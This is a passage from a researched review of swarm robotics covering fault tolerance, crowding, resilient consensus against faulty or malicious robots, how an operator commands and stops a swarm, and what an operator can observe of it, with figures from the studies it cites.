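A larger group takes longer to get clear because it has farther to move and moves more slowly. On average it has to move half its own diameter, which grows with the square root of the number of robots, and its speed is inversely proportional to that square root. Self-repair time is distance divided by speed, so it grows in direct proportion to the number of robots, at about 88 seconds per robot.

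A larger group has more robots that can fail. Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that each robot ran for eight hours on average before failing, a figure from a two-year record of 13 other robots, and that the group could cope as long as no more than 10% of its members had failed. A group of ten needs about 15 minutes to get clear, and on average 0.3 robots fail in that time, well within the limit of one. A group of 40 needs almost an hour, long enough for about five robots to fail when the group can tolerate only four. Its calculated reliability was 0.5. When the average time before failure was increased to 24 hours, the largest group with a reliability of 0.9 grew from 20 robots to 70.

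The 40-robot figure is an extrapolation from trials with ten, and it assumes every failure is of the worst kind. Self-repair times also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 417 seconds for a single motor failure. The general argument is stronger than the figure because it assumes only that repair time grows with the group and that the swarm can tolerate a limited share of failed robots. Bjerknes and Winfield confined the argument to tasks whose result depends on robots interacting. If any robot could do the job alone and the others only speed it up, one stuck robot need not hold back the rest. The moorland search is mostly a job of this kind, so a drone stranded on a rock would reduce the team's coverage but probably would not make the mission fail.

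### Finding and removing faulty robots

Bjerknes and Winfield concluded that swarms need an "immune response", in which robots detect faulty neighbors and limit the harm those neighbors do. Otherwise a swarm relies on passive fault tolerance, which means having enough spare robots to carry on without intervention. IRIDIA's *From Fireflies to Fault Tolerant Swarms of Robots* describes an early detection method. Robots flash their lights in synchrony with their neighbors, and a robot that stops flashing is presumed broken. This works well for detecting a dead robot, but one with failed motors could keep flashing normally.

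In a 2016 doctoral thesis, Millard proposed that each robot simulate its neighbors and compare their predicted and actual movements. A robot that should be driving but is standing still would then show up as faulty even if its lights worked. An inaccurate simulation, such as one that ignores mud or wind, might flag healthy robots.

Another approach compares the robots with one another. *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (2024) presents a detector modeled on the immune system. Each robot records short samples of data such as its speed, turning and power use. The detector raises a pattern's suspicion score when one robot keeps showing it and lowers the score when other robots show it too. In experiments where robots gradually degraded while collecting objects, the swarm kept 70% to 97% of its fault-free performance on average. The comparison would presumably be less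 useful if every robot wore out in the same way at the same time.

A stuck robot can still be an obstacle after its fault is detected. O'Keeffe (2025), in *Anticipating Degradation*, points out that most current robots cannot repair themselves or each other. Shutting down a faulty robot stops it from anchoring the group, but in his simulations the abandoned robots could block corridors two metres wide. Sending robots back to base while they could still move worked as well as shutting them down, or better, in almost all cases. However, early return requires a base where someone can service the robots, and it gives up part of the original promise of swarms because the swarm then depends on maintenance rather than on tolerating losses.

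More recent work deals with harder cases. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) addresses faults that come and go, such as a loose connection. Existing detectors are probably too slow to catch these faults, so its robots organize themselves into a hierarchy that they use to monitor one another. In *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Robot Coordination with Limited Sensing within Confined Environments* (2025), robots with very limited sensing use a map to judge whether an obstacle they have bumped into is a broken-down robot. Some of these methods need extra communication or structure, which reduces the simplicity that made swarms attractive.

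### Crowding

Robots in a swarm can obstruct each other even when every one of them works perfectly. Whether adding robots makes this worse depends on whether the space grows too. If a rescue team doubles both its drones and the area of moor they cover, each drone has about as many neighbors as before, and local rules keep the communication per robot manageable. If the team doubles the drones over the same square kilometre, they meet more often, and local rules cannot create more room.

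According to *Towards Swarm Calculus* (2012), performance in many swarm systems follows a similar curve as density increases. It rises at first, sometimes faster than the number of robots, because the robots can cooperate more. It then levels off and falls as interference outweighs the gains from cooperation. Even turning to avoid a neighbor can reduce performance. In a simulation in *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots* (2025), robots rotate on the spot to avoid collisions and collect no new samples until they move on. *Swarm Engineering Through Quantitative Measurement of Swarm Robotic Principles in a 10,000 Robot Swarm* (2019) tests scalability by counting the robots that are avoiding one another instead of working. It treats a method as scalable around a given size if doubling the swarm less than doubles the interference.

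Average performance can hide runs in which crowding causes severe failures. Kuckling, Luckey and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Run Large-scale Multi-Robot Systems on the Edge?*, ran the same simulations many times and recorded every result. In one simulation, up to 20 robots pushed scattered objects toward a goal, with 1,000 runs for each group size. Performance was best at around six robots. With ten or more, some groups finished the job while others jammed. In a beacon-seeking task like Bjerknes and Winfield's, the swarm reached its top speed at about 15 robots, but some runs also began to stall at that size.

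The third simulation modeled a planned warehouse where robots carry goods along overhead rails. The number of robots reaching their destinations rose in step with the number entering, up to about 10,000 an hour. Around that rate, a few of the 96 runs jammed, and more did at higher rates until every run jammed. Over part of the range, some runs worked at full capacity while others delivered almost nothing. The warehouse design could combine local negotiation at rail crossings with central coordination, so it is only partly a decentralized swarm.

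An engineer who raises the number of robots until average performance peaks may choose a size at which the swarm sometimes jams. Kuckling and colleagues suggest that such a swarm could run well for a long time before suddenly breaking down, so a short test might not reveal the problem. In one version of their mathematical model, a swarm of a given size has two stable states, flowing and jammed. If real swarms behave this way, removing a few robots may not clear a jam, even if the smaller group would have worked from a fresh start. The researchers have yet to match the model to a real breakdown.

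The best field data on crowding come from OFFSET, a program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, that aimed to deploy up to 250 air and ground vehicles in mock towns. Brown and Adams (2023) studied one team's vehicles in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*. The team used a hybrid architecture in which a central dispatcher assigned tasks and relayed positions, while each vehicle planned its own route. The results are therefore much stronger evidence about the effects of crowding than about local rules.

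The team planned for 240 vehicles, but they did not all fit in the launch areas, because satellite positioning on these small vehicles could be wrong by up to 5 metres and DARPA had deliberately kept the areas small. With the team's minimum safety distances, a strip of road 170 metres long and 7.5 metres wide had room for 130 vehicles. The expected launch area at the site finally chosen, about 37 by 41 metres, had room for 206.

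Brown and Adams then simulated 60 drones inspecting 12 buildings, with different spacings and numbers of launch waves. A drone counted as blocked when it could find no clear path, and it then hovered, using up its battery, while it looked for one. Most blockages occurred in or near the launch area. Spacing the drones 4 or 5 metres apart instead of 2 reduced the total time they spent blocked, but it often increased the number of blockages, because tightly packed drones got stuck for so long that few flew far enough to be blocked again elsewhere.

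Launching the drones in waves 90 seconds apart reduced total blocked time, but the best number of waves depended on where the drones were going. For one set of buildings, blocked time was lowest with two waves and rose with more. For another set, it kept falling up to three waves. A number that worked for one mission therefore couldn't safely be carried over to the next.

The team had 183 vehicles for the field exercise. On 16 November, the day Brown and Adams analyzed, it placed 91 in the launch area and deployed 74, many of them more than once. The deployment was less than a third of the planned size. Congestion was frequent but mostly brief. In the first hour, 241 blockages lasted a minute or less, 195 of those less than 30 seconds, and very few lasted more than a minute. Simulations of the same mission plan produced blockages at similar times, with a correlation of 0.82.

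Central control can schedule which robots use the space and when, although it does not create more space any more than decentralized control does. Drone shows, for example, launch thousands of aircraft in alternating rows. Scheduling is much harder when tasks change during the mission and some drones return for new batteries while others are taking off.

### Robots that spread false information

Local communication can also spread errors through the group. Under the ordinary consensus rule, a drone with a broken receiver can become an unintended leader. According to *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022), a malicious robot can use the same weakness to pull the group to any value. No central unit compares all the reports, so each robot has to decide which neighbors' reports to trust.

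Resilient consensus is a family of methods for reaching agreement despite faulty or malicious robots. A common one, W-MSR, ignores extreme values. The designer chooses F, the number of such neighbors that each robot should tolerate. At every step, a robot discards up to F of the highest values above its own and up to F of the lowest values below it, then averages the rest with its own value.

Suppose a drone at 50 metres receives altitudes of 45, 48, 55 and 60 metres from honest neighbors and a false value of 500 from another. A plain average of all six would send it to 126 metres. With F set to 1, the drone discards 45 and 500, averages the rest and moves to 53.25 metres. If the dishonest drone sent 58 instead, the filter would keep that value, so a plausible lie can still influence the result. In a suitable network, the method guarantees that the honest robots agree on a value between their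 own lowest and highest starting values.

A suitable network needs more than a path between every pair of robots. For example, ten drones might form two groups of five, one at 40 metres and the other at 60. Each drone is linked to everyone in its own group and paired with one drone in the other. An attacker would have to disable at least five drones to cut this network in two. But with F set to 1, every drone discards its partner's altitude as an extreme value, so the two groups never agree, even though no drone is sending a false altitude. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) makes the same general point, that high connectivity is not enough.

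The property that matters is r-robustness. *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024) defines a network as r-robust if, for any two separate groups of robots, at least one group contains a robot with r or more neighbors outside that group. This ensures that outside information can get in even after the robots discard extreme values. If each honest robot may have up to F bad neighbors, a robustness of 2F + 1 is sufficient, which requires at least five robots for F = 1 and nine for F = 2. *A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks* (2024) gives an exact condition for networks with at most F malicious robots in total, which also takes into account how many robots have the necessary outside links.

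These requirements conflict with the reasons for using a swarm. Robustness requires many links, but a swarm limits communication by keeping the number of neighbors small, and a search team has to spread out to cover ground. Drones in a long line could not tolerate even one drone that sends false information, because each has at most two neighbors. *Resilient Average Consensus* (2022) warns that the network conditions may be hard to satisfy in practice. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) notes that they are also hard to check. A direct check on twenty drones would involve about 1.7 billion pairs of groups, and the links change as the drones move.

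Filtering extreme values also works only when several robots report the same quantity. If a drone with a fogged lens marks a gully as searched, its neighbors have no readings of their own to check this against. They could detect the error only by searching part of the gully again, which takes time the swarm was supposed to save.

### What keeps swarms out of practical use

In *Towards applied swarm robotics* (June 2025), Kegeleirs and Birattari reviewed why nobody had yet reported a commercial or industrial deployment of a robot swarm. They blamed hardware first. The small, cheap robots that laboratories can afford in large numbers have noisy sensors and unreliable motors, so researchers simplify the tasks. In many object-collection experiments, for example, the robots do not carry anything. Laboratory swarms also tend to be densely packed, while many of the proposed uses, such as search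 and rescue, would spread the robots thinly and may need different rules.

Besides the gap between simulation and hardware, Kegeleirs and Birattari warn of a deployment gap, where a controller can fail when engineers move it from one type of robot to another. A successful trial with e-pucks is therefore weak evidence about outdoor drones, even if both run the same rule. Kegeleirs and Birattari recommend testing controllers on more than one platform and on more capable machines.

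Kegeleirs and Birattari also criticize how researchers think about swarms. Fault tolerance, flexibility and scalability are part of the usual definition of swarm robotics, and researchers often assume that a swarm has these properties instead of testing for them. The failure and crowding studies support this criticism. Kegeleirs and Birattari think that insisting strictly on decentralization has kept engineers from using central components where these would help, and that swarms could be more useful as scouts for people or other machines than as self-contained systems.

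The article is a perspective piece by two swarm researchers and does not measure how much each barrier matters. Some of the barriers it describes would remain even with better robots. The researchers think drone technology is already good enough for tasks such as aerial surveillance, but swarm flights usually need special permission. They attribute much of regulators' and operators' reluctance to uncertainty about what a swarm will do and to the difficulty of explaining its collective decisions.

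## How an operator commands a swarm

When a search leader asks for a drone at the ravine, a central dispatch program can send one and reassign its strip. A decentralized swarm has no central program to carry out such a request, so the operator has to change something that the robots' local rules respond to, then wait until the change takes effect across the group. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) identifies four ways to do this: selecting a behavior, changing a behavior's parameters, steering a few leader robots, or altering the real or virtual environment that the robots sense.

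These channels have the advantage that one command can serve any number of robots. Drawing a search area on a map takes the same effort for ten drones as for a hundred, provided the drones can avoid each other without help. If the operator has to attend to each robot separately, the work grows in proportion to the number of robots. Kolling and colleagues point out that the advantage shrinks once the operator divides the swarm, as complex missions usually require. A leader who sends some drones to the ravine and keeps the rest on the plateau has two groups to manage, and the groups may get in each other's way.

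An operator can broadcast a command to every robot in range or send it to a gateway robot, which passes it on. One 112-robot swarm in the survey received new software this way. An operator can also stand among the robots and signal to them by gesture. In one system, the operator gestures with an orange glove, and the robots whose cameras can see it compare their readings to agree on what the gesture means.

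### Selecting a behavior

Suppose the walker's family reports that he was heading for the ravine, and the search leader selects "gather" with the ravine as the meeting point. The laptop broadcasts a code for the behavior and the ravine's coordinates. Each drone that receives them replaces its search rule with a gathering rule, turns toward the ravine and keeps its distance from nearby drones. The swarm arrives some minutes later as a loose cluster.

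Drones behind a ridge may miss the broadcast and go on searching. When the others leave, these drones stop receiving messages from them, respond as if they had crashed, and move into the gap. The swarm is then split into two groups following different rules.

A command that reaches every drone can still have the wrong effect if the operator misjudges what the behavior will do. Kolling and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose whether a simulated swarm, scattered among obstacles, should spread out or gather to cover as much ground as possible. Participants chose correctly about 60% of the time at first, not much better than guessing, and about 80% by the end of 50 trials.

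### Changing parameters

The search leader might instead want the drones to fly in a more orderly flock while they cross to another part of the moor. The laptop then broadcasts a higher alignment gain. Each drone stores the new number and turns more strongly toward its neighbors' headings until the drones line up.

A gain that suits ten drones may be too low for twenty, as in Verdoucq and colleagues' simulations, even if it is transmitted correctly. If only half the drones receive an updated gain, the rest keep using the old one, and the value on the operator's screen is wrong for half the swarm.

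Kolling and colleagues found that designers usually set parameters before deployment, and that researchers had hardly studied operators changing them during a mission. One simulated system gave each aircraft a "personality" with four characteristics. One, conformity, determined whether the aircraft acted on an operator's suggestion that targets were likely in an area. An aircraft could therefore receive a suggestion correctly and ignore it, which might confuse an operator who expected obedience. The system's designers reported no user study.

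### Steering leaders

An operator can also fly one drone by joystick and rely on the others to follow. When the leader turns toward the ravine, its neighbors detect the turn and adjust their headings, and then their neighbors do the same. This gives finer control than choosing from a list, but the operator needs a fast link to the leader and has to allow for the delay before drones far from the leader react.

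The delay before a swarm follows a command depends heavily on which drone the operator steers. Suppose ten drones in a line settle their headings by the consensus rule, and the operator turns the drone at one end and holds it on the new heading. The slowest-fading part of the followers' error takes about 25 units of time to halve, compared with 7.1 for the same line without a leader. Convergence is slower with a leader because the leader never adjusts toward the others, so the followers have to make the whole change. If the operator steers the fifth drone instead, the halving time drops to about 8.6 units because no follower is more than five links away.

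The swarm can also dilute the leader's influence. In experiments that Kolling and colleagues review, operators had better control when robots could recognize a leader and copy its heading than when the leader looked like any other robot and only shifted the average heading. When sensing errors were large, however, the unmarked leaders worked better. Choosing new leaders automatically as the communication links changed also improved control. If the only leader crashes or flies out of its neighbors' range, the operator can no longer steer the swarm this way.

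### Changing the environment

In the fourth channel, the robots keep their local rules and the operator changes what those rules respond to. The search leader might place a virtual beacon over the ravine on the map. Drones within the beacon's radius turn toward it, and the others continue as before. The beacon works until it expires or the leader removes it, so a forgotten one can keep attracting drones after the ground party has searched the spot. It may have little effect if drones rarely pass near the ravine. In an earlier experiment covered by the survey, untrained operators did better by selecting behaviors than by placing beacons that triggered the same behaviors.

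Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, tested how much influence beacons should have. Their simulated robots behaved like honeybees looking for a nest. They left a hub, explored, reported the quality of the sites they found and recruited others until the swarm committed to one site. In one simulation, an operator unaware of nearby hazards kept using beacons to try to attract robots to the best site. The swarm lost at most 21% of its robots when the beacon was weak and affected only those already exploring nearby. It lost at least 80% when a stronger beacon also drew robots out of the hub.

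The researchers then recruited 36 people, each of whom guided 100 simulated robots through three missions with information of varying quality. A third could place eight beacons at once, and a third could place one. The last third could also place one, but software limited how many robots would leave the hub in response. The table shows how often the swarm chose the best site, out of 12 missions in each case.

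| Operator's information | Eight beacons | One beacon | One beacon with software limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 6 | 11 | 9 |
| Best site missing | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Site quality mislabeled | 11 | 7 | 5 |

Overall, the swarm chose the best site in 60% of missions, compared with 34% of simulations without an operator. People with eight beacons were more likely to explore and check the map's information, which helped when the map was wrong. But they could also keep interrupting the swarm's decision. In seven of their 36 missions, the swarm failed to settle on any site within about 16 minutes, compared with one of 36 for people with a single beacon.

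The differences between eight beacons and one were not statistically significant in any row of the table, but the analysis did support the broader finding that the effect of influence depended on the quality of the information. The software limit had performed best with simulated operators but did worst overall with real ones, so success with simulated operators is weak evidence that a command system will suit people.

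### Stopping a swarm

Stopping a swarm is the hardest test of a command channel because the order has to reach every robot, including lost or faulty ones. Steering a leader is a poor way to do it, since the other robots may fly past the leader when it halts. A beacon affects only the robots near it. Selecting a behavior such as "land" is the most direct method, and the operator can broadcast the order or have the robots pass it on.

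A broadcast reaches every robot in range almost at once. An order relayed from robot to robot takes longer, and the delay depends on the shape of the network. Suppose each hop takes 0.2 seconds. In a line of 100 robots, an order sent from one end needs 99 hops to reach the other, which takes 19.8 seconds. In a ten-by-ten grid where each robot can reach only its immediate neighbours in the same row or column, the order needs 18 hops to travel between opposite corners, which takes 3.6 seconds. A drone flying at 4 metres per second would cover about 79 metres before the order reached it at the far end of the line, or about 14 metres at the far corner of the grid. Confirmation from the far end of the line would take another 19.8 seconds to reach the operator.

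Message loss also affects a broadcast and a relay differently. Suppose each transmission independently has a 1% chance of failing and is not repeated. A broadcast to 100 robots misses one robot on average. In a line, a single failed hop cuts off every robot beyond it, so the order reaches only about 63 of the 100 on average. Both methods have about a 37% chance of reaching all 100, but when a transmission fails, the relay usually leaves far more robots flying. If each robot in the line sends the order twice, the chance of reaching the far end rises to 99%. A grid is less vulnerable to a single failed hop because it offers many alternative routes.

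Combining a broadcast with relay between robots is safer than relying on either alone, because robots that receive the broadcast can repeat it to those behind a ridge. Robots should accept a stop order from a single neighbor without averaging it with other messages, since a filter like the one in resilient consensus might discard it as an extreme value. However, a malicious robot could then ground the swarm with a false order. A digital signature that every robot can check would let robots accept the order quickly and make forgery much harder.

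Some robots may still miss the order. One solution is to make flight depend on a permission that expires. The operator's station sends out a new time-stamped permission every second, and a drone begins to end its flight safely once its newest permission is 30 seconds old. To stop the swarm, the operator sends the order and stops issuing permissions. Any working drone that misses the order then starts to end its flight within 30 seconds, provided the drones' clocks agree. The time stamp prevents neighbors from renewing an old permission by passing it back and forth.

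In the line of 100 robots, each permission is 19.8 seconds old when it reaches the far end, so the time limit leaves about 10 seconds to cover lost messages. A shorter limit stops lost drones sooner but also grounds healthy drones when a hill briefly blocks the signal. A very short limit would remove one of the main benefits of decentralized control, the swarm's ability to keep searching without the operator's station.

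The safe ending also needs careful definition. Cutting the motors is reasonable for many wheeled robots, but it would make a quadcopter fall, possibly onto the ground party. Hovering is impossible for a fixed-wing aircraft, and it drains a quadcopter's battery and may leave it in a rescue helicopter's path. Even a halt command can cause a collision if one drone receives it and another does not. A drone flying at 4 metres per second, 10 metres behind a halted neighbor, has 2.5 seconds to avoid it.

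The search leader therefore needs separate commands to hold position, leave an area, land and, as a last resort, cut the motors. The first three should keep collision avoidance running. A mass landing also needs enough space, since twenty drones returning to one small field would crowd each other as the OFFSET vehicles did in their launch area.

### When waiting helps

Neglect benevolence is the property that a swarm can perform better if the operator waits before giving the next command. Another order can make matters worse, even when the swarm is drifting off course and the operator will probably want to correct it at once.

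Suppose two drones with a radio range of 200 metres are ordered to fly east side by side, 150 metres apart. Because of compass errors, the northern drone flies 20 degrees north of east and the southern drone 20 degrees south of east. At 4 metres per second, the gap between them grows by about 27 metres in 10 seconds. They then compare headings, settle on the average and fly parallel, and a cohesion rule gradually brings them back to 150 metres. If the operator repeats the order to fly east just after they agree, each drone goes back to its own faulty compass. After another 10 seconds they are about 205 metres apart, too far to compare headings again. If the operator had waited until they were back at 150 metres, the same order would have left them within range.

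In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people each guided 40 simulated ground robots around a 100-by-100-metre area containing 40 targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at the same time. The operator could stop the robots, give them a heading or apply flocking rules that kept them together. Each robot misread the heading by a random amount, then averaged its heading with its neighbors' every 2 seconds.

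Each participant worked under three conditions: no delay, a 10-second delay in each direction, and the same delay with a display that predicted where the robots would be. With the delay, an operator had to wait 20 seconds to see a command take effect.

| Condition | Targets found | Commands given | Algebraic connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 19.9 | 27.8 | 0.084 |
| Delay | 16.7 | 17.8 | 0.111 |
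| Delay with prediction | 18.9 | 18.9 | 0.116 |

Participants gave fewer commands when the link was delayed, and the swarm stayed better connected. Walker and colleagues interpret this as evidence of neglect benevolence, because the robots had longer to settle between commands. The evidence is indirect, since participants also found fewer targets with the delay. The delay may have improved connectivity while making participants' decisions worse. With the predictive display, the number of targets found did not differ significantly from the number found with no delay.

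The participants also used the flocking rules differently. Some applied them early and often, which improved coverage but made the robots' headings less accurate, while others gave the headings more time to settle. A companion paper, *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), describes the two strategies as equally successful, so there may be no single right waiting time, even within one task.

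Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, formally defined the idea and proved that it occurs in a class of linear systems. They also developed an algorithm for calculating the best time to give a command. A small linear example shows how waiting can save time. Suppose drones are about to climb from the ground to 100 metres, each at a speed proportional to its remaining climb, when the operator decides on 50 metres instead. If the operator sends the new height at once, the drones climb at half the speed and take 3.9 units of time to get within a metre of it. If the operator waits 0.7 units, the drones are just passing 50 metres when the command arrives and can level off immediately.

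All the drones in this example start at the same height, so the same moment is best for all of them. If they start at different heights, the best moment is a compromise that is much harder to judge by eye. The proof shows that waiting can help in some swarms, but a time calculated from a linear model may be wrong for real drones because the model leaves out momentum, speed limits and collision avoidance.

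People can learn some of this timing. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which participants watched a simulated swarm move from random positions toward one formation and chose when to redirect it to a second. They tried to get the swarm into the second formation as early as possible. Participants learned to approximate the best time, and displays of the quantities the robots were agreeing on could improve their performance. However, they were practicing one repeated maneuver, which is easier than judging a new situation on the moor.

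A stop order has to work from any state the swarm might be in, including halfway through a change of formation, because a search leader may need to clear the airspace for a helicopter immediately.

### Designs that restore a point of command

Several research groups have tried to give the operator one place to direct a swarm without returning to an ordinary dispatcher. In *Self-organizing nervous systems for robot swarms*, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had robots form a temporary hierarchy with one robot as the "brain". Sensor data from the other robots travels up the hierarchy and instructions travel down. The robots can split into several hierarchies, merge them and replace a failed brain. They tested the design with real aerial and ground robots and with up to 250 robots in simulation.

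A hierarchy can also reduce the number of hops a stop order takes. If each robot passes the order to three others, it can reach 100 robots in four hops, or 0.8 seconds at 0.2 seconds a hop. This works only if each robot is within radio range of the three it passes the order to. Robots strung out along a valley still have to relay messages one by one. A brain robot gives a person an obvious point of contact, but the missions tested how the robots coordinated, so they are weaker evidence of how well a person could command them.

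*Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2022) describes a command that does not depend on the number of robots. The operator shades areas of a map to show where the robots should spend more or less time. Every robot receives the same map and plans its own movements, taking into account where the others report having been. If a ravine has 60% of the map's weight, the swarm aims to spend 60% of its time there.

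To compare the map with the swarm's movements, the method describes both as combinations of wave patterns, from broad to fine. The robots try to reduce this measure of the difference:

E = Σ Λₖ(cₖ − φₖ)², summed over every pattern k

Here φₖ is the amount of pattern k in the operator's map, cₖ is the amount of that pattern in the record of where the robots have spent their time, and Λₖ is a weight that is larger for broad patterns than for fine ones. The formula leaves out a constant that scales the total. The record is an average over the robots, so adding robots does not change what the operator has to draw.

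In simulation, groups of 10, 25 and 50 robots all matched the same map after about 20 minutes. When the simulator disabled every robot in one of two target areas, the remaining robots spread over both areas again without a new command. The field test began with four ground robots. Hardware problems reduced them to two, which continued to follow the operator's map.

A larger swarm does more work under the same command. In a 30-minute search, ten robots that spend 60% of their time in the ravine provide 180 robot-minutes of searching there, while 50 robots provide 900. Consistent with this, Meyer and colleagues found that larger simulated swarms detected more objects. The method is too slow to use as a stop command. In another field trial, rovers took about 40 seconds to move away from a target after the researchers changed it into an area to avoid. A robot that missed such an update would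 presumably keep following the old map, because commands remain active until the operator replaces them.

*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets operators give instructions in ordinary language. The system expresses mission rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. A rule might require that whenever a robot finds an injured person, a rescue eventually follows. Software converts the rules into a diagram of permitted task sequences. A large language model then proposes the steps for each task, the operator can check or change them, and a scheduling program assigns them to robots.

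The system is a hybrid with strong central control. In the hardware trial, a server coordinated the groups, tablets planned each group's work, and the robots carried out assigned steps. Temporal logic can guarantee that a plan follows the stated order, but not that the rules match what the operator meant or that the robots can physically carry it out. The researchers acknowledge that they assumed reliable execution and continuous communication.

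In simulation with 40 robots, the system completed 96% of tasks, compared with 76% for the best alternative. The user study had 18 volunteers, only three of them with relevant expertise. Compared with manual planning, the system cut the average number of interventions from 3.49 to 0.79 and the time non-experts took to plan from 101 seconds to 48. The abstract reports a 49% reduction in "physiological stress", but in the results this figure comes from a questionnaire on which participants rated their own workload. Stress fell by about 11% based on measurements such as heart rate.

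In the hardware trial, three operators supervised eight robots on a miniature industrial site of 16 by 14 metres. The robots completed every task, but the operators intervened about 50 times in 10 minutes, which is a lot of human involvement for so few robots. In a separate test without human checking, the quality score of the plans fell from 9.8 to 5.9. The system took about 30 seconds on average to respond to a new task in simulation, so an emergency stop would need a route that does not wait for a language model.

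### Central command with backups

Another option is to keep a central commander and protect it against failure. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026), in *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, recommend this for missions where failure could cost lives or damage critical infrastructure. Their design has backup command nodes that take over automatically and a mesh network with several routes for each message. They argue that a central commander can plan for the whole group, explain its decisions and give people a clear place to intervene.

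The comparison rests on analysis of earlier literature, not on an experiment. The researchers did not run the same mission under different architectures or measure how well operators performed. They gave each architecture a qualitative rating on six measures:

| Architecture | Efficiency | Predictability | Adaptability | Human integration | Fault tolerance | Communication robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
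| Centralized | High | High | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Hybrid | High | Medium | High | Low | High | High |
| Decentralized | Medium | Low | Low | Low | High | High |

According to the abstract, centralized architectures with these backups outperform the alternatives on all metrics. But in the ratings, centralized control comes last on fault tolerance and communication robustness, even with the backups. The main text concludes more moderately that the choice between centralized and hybrid control is a trade-off between easier oversight and greater resilience.

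Backups do not remove common-cause failures, such as a bug that both command nodes share or a jammer that cuts the drones off from both. Switching between nodes also creates a risk of conflicting orders. If the link between the main laptop and its backup fails while both can still reach the drones, each may act as the commander, so the drones need a rule for deciding which one to obey.

Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich also recommend that robots make some decisions themselves within limits set by the commander, and fall back on local behavior when communication fails. This makes their preferred design a hybrid under the usual definition, close to the mostly central hybrid that Vásárhelyi favors. Yet they rate hybrids low on human integration, which is hard to accept without more evidence. A hybrid can still give the operator one place to set goals and order a stop, as the system that Chen and colleagues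 tested gave its operators a central route for directing tasks.

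## What an operator can see of a swarm

A search leader needs a reasonably accurate idea of what the drones are doing to choose a useful command. Decentralized control makes this idea harder to form at all three of Endsley's levels of situation awareness. Reports arrive late or not at all, no drone stores a group plan that a screen could display, and the group can change in ways that are hard to predict from the motion of individual drones.

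### Late and missing reports

A dispatcher needs a report from every drone before it can assign tasks, so the laptop receives a full picture as a by-product. Drones that follow local rules can search without reporting to the laptop, so a full picture requires extra communication. If twenty drones form a line leading away from the laptop and each sends its position once a second, the nearest drone has to transmit 20 reports a second, its own and 19 relayed from drones farther out. The whole line makes 210 transmissions a second, while local coordination would need only 20 broadcasts. Local rules are attractive in large groups because each robot's communication load stays constant as the group grows, but that advantage disappears once an operator wants to see every robot.

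If the laptop shows each drone at its last reported position, the map combines positions from different times. A drone that reported from the mouth of the ravine a minute ago could now be 240 metres away, but its symbol still makes the ravine look occupied. One remedy is to fade old symbols and surround each with a circle whose radius grows by 4 metres a second, the drone's flying speed.

A drone that stops reporting may have crashed or only lost contact. When a drone that relays messages fails, several symbols on the operator's display can freeze even though only one aircraft is down.

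People can do some work with a swarm without seeing all of it. *Multi-Operator Control of Connectivity-Preserving Robot Swarms* (Miyauchi, 2024) reports a study in which 52 participants worked in pairs, sharing a simulated swarm under distributed control. Each participant saw only a first-person view of the immediate surroundings. The robots maintained a communication network between the two operators, who could send each other robots through it. Being able to exchange robots encouraged them to switch between working alone and together as the situation required. The search leader needs a wider view, because someone has to notice if no drone has visited a corner of the moor.

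### Recognizing what the group is doing

A drone following local rules can report its current rule and the patch of ground it is heading for. The operator has no task list to read, so even with perfect reports, they have to work out what the reports imply together. For example, twenty reports may imply that the northeast corner will be searched last, even though no single report contains that information.

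Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016), in *Characterizing Human Perception of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, showed people robots gathering, flocking or dispersing amid background noise. Participants recognized gathering more easily than the other two behaviors.

A partial failure inside a flock is even harder to judge. In *Is something amiss?*, Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2021) recruited people online and showed them 21 30-second simulations in random order. The robots flocked by consensus, but degraded robots broke from it, so the fault showed in how they moved relative to the others. The proportion of degraded robots varied, and some participants' clips included no degradation. Participants tried to detect the degradation and estimate its extent, and they rated their confidence in the estimate.

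The proportion of degraded robots affected detection, accuracy and confidence, but there was no evidence of the expected linear effect. The leader on the moor could not assume that a failure affecting twice as many drones would be twice as easy to notice or measure.

In *Detecting Swarm Degradation*, Capiola, Johnson and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and concluded that people are "not competent" at detecting and estimating degradation in flocking. That conclusion applies to people watching simulations of this one behavior. An operator who knew how a particular swarm normally moved might do better, but would also have to deal with missing reports and other work.

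The replication also tested an automated measure called cluster analysis, which groups robots that are close together. Robots that stop matching their neighbors' headings tend to drift away, so a failing flock may break into several clusters. The clusters correlated with the swarm's reliability, which is promising, but the correlation does not show how often an alarm based on clusters would miss a failure or go off without one. A search team may also split its drones deliberately, which would produce clusters in a healthy swarm. The researchers recommended further work to make the analysis usable in real time.

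A swarm can look disordered on the screen and still perform well. In an earlier foraging experiment that Capiola and colleagues mention, the swarms with the most degraded robots collected the most targets, yet participants were least willing to trust them. Hamdan, Capiola and Alarcon later found no statistical evidence that degradation changed people's trust or reliance, so an operator's trust is not a reliable way to detect faults.

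### Predicting the next change

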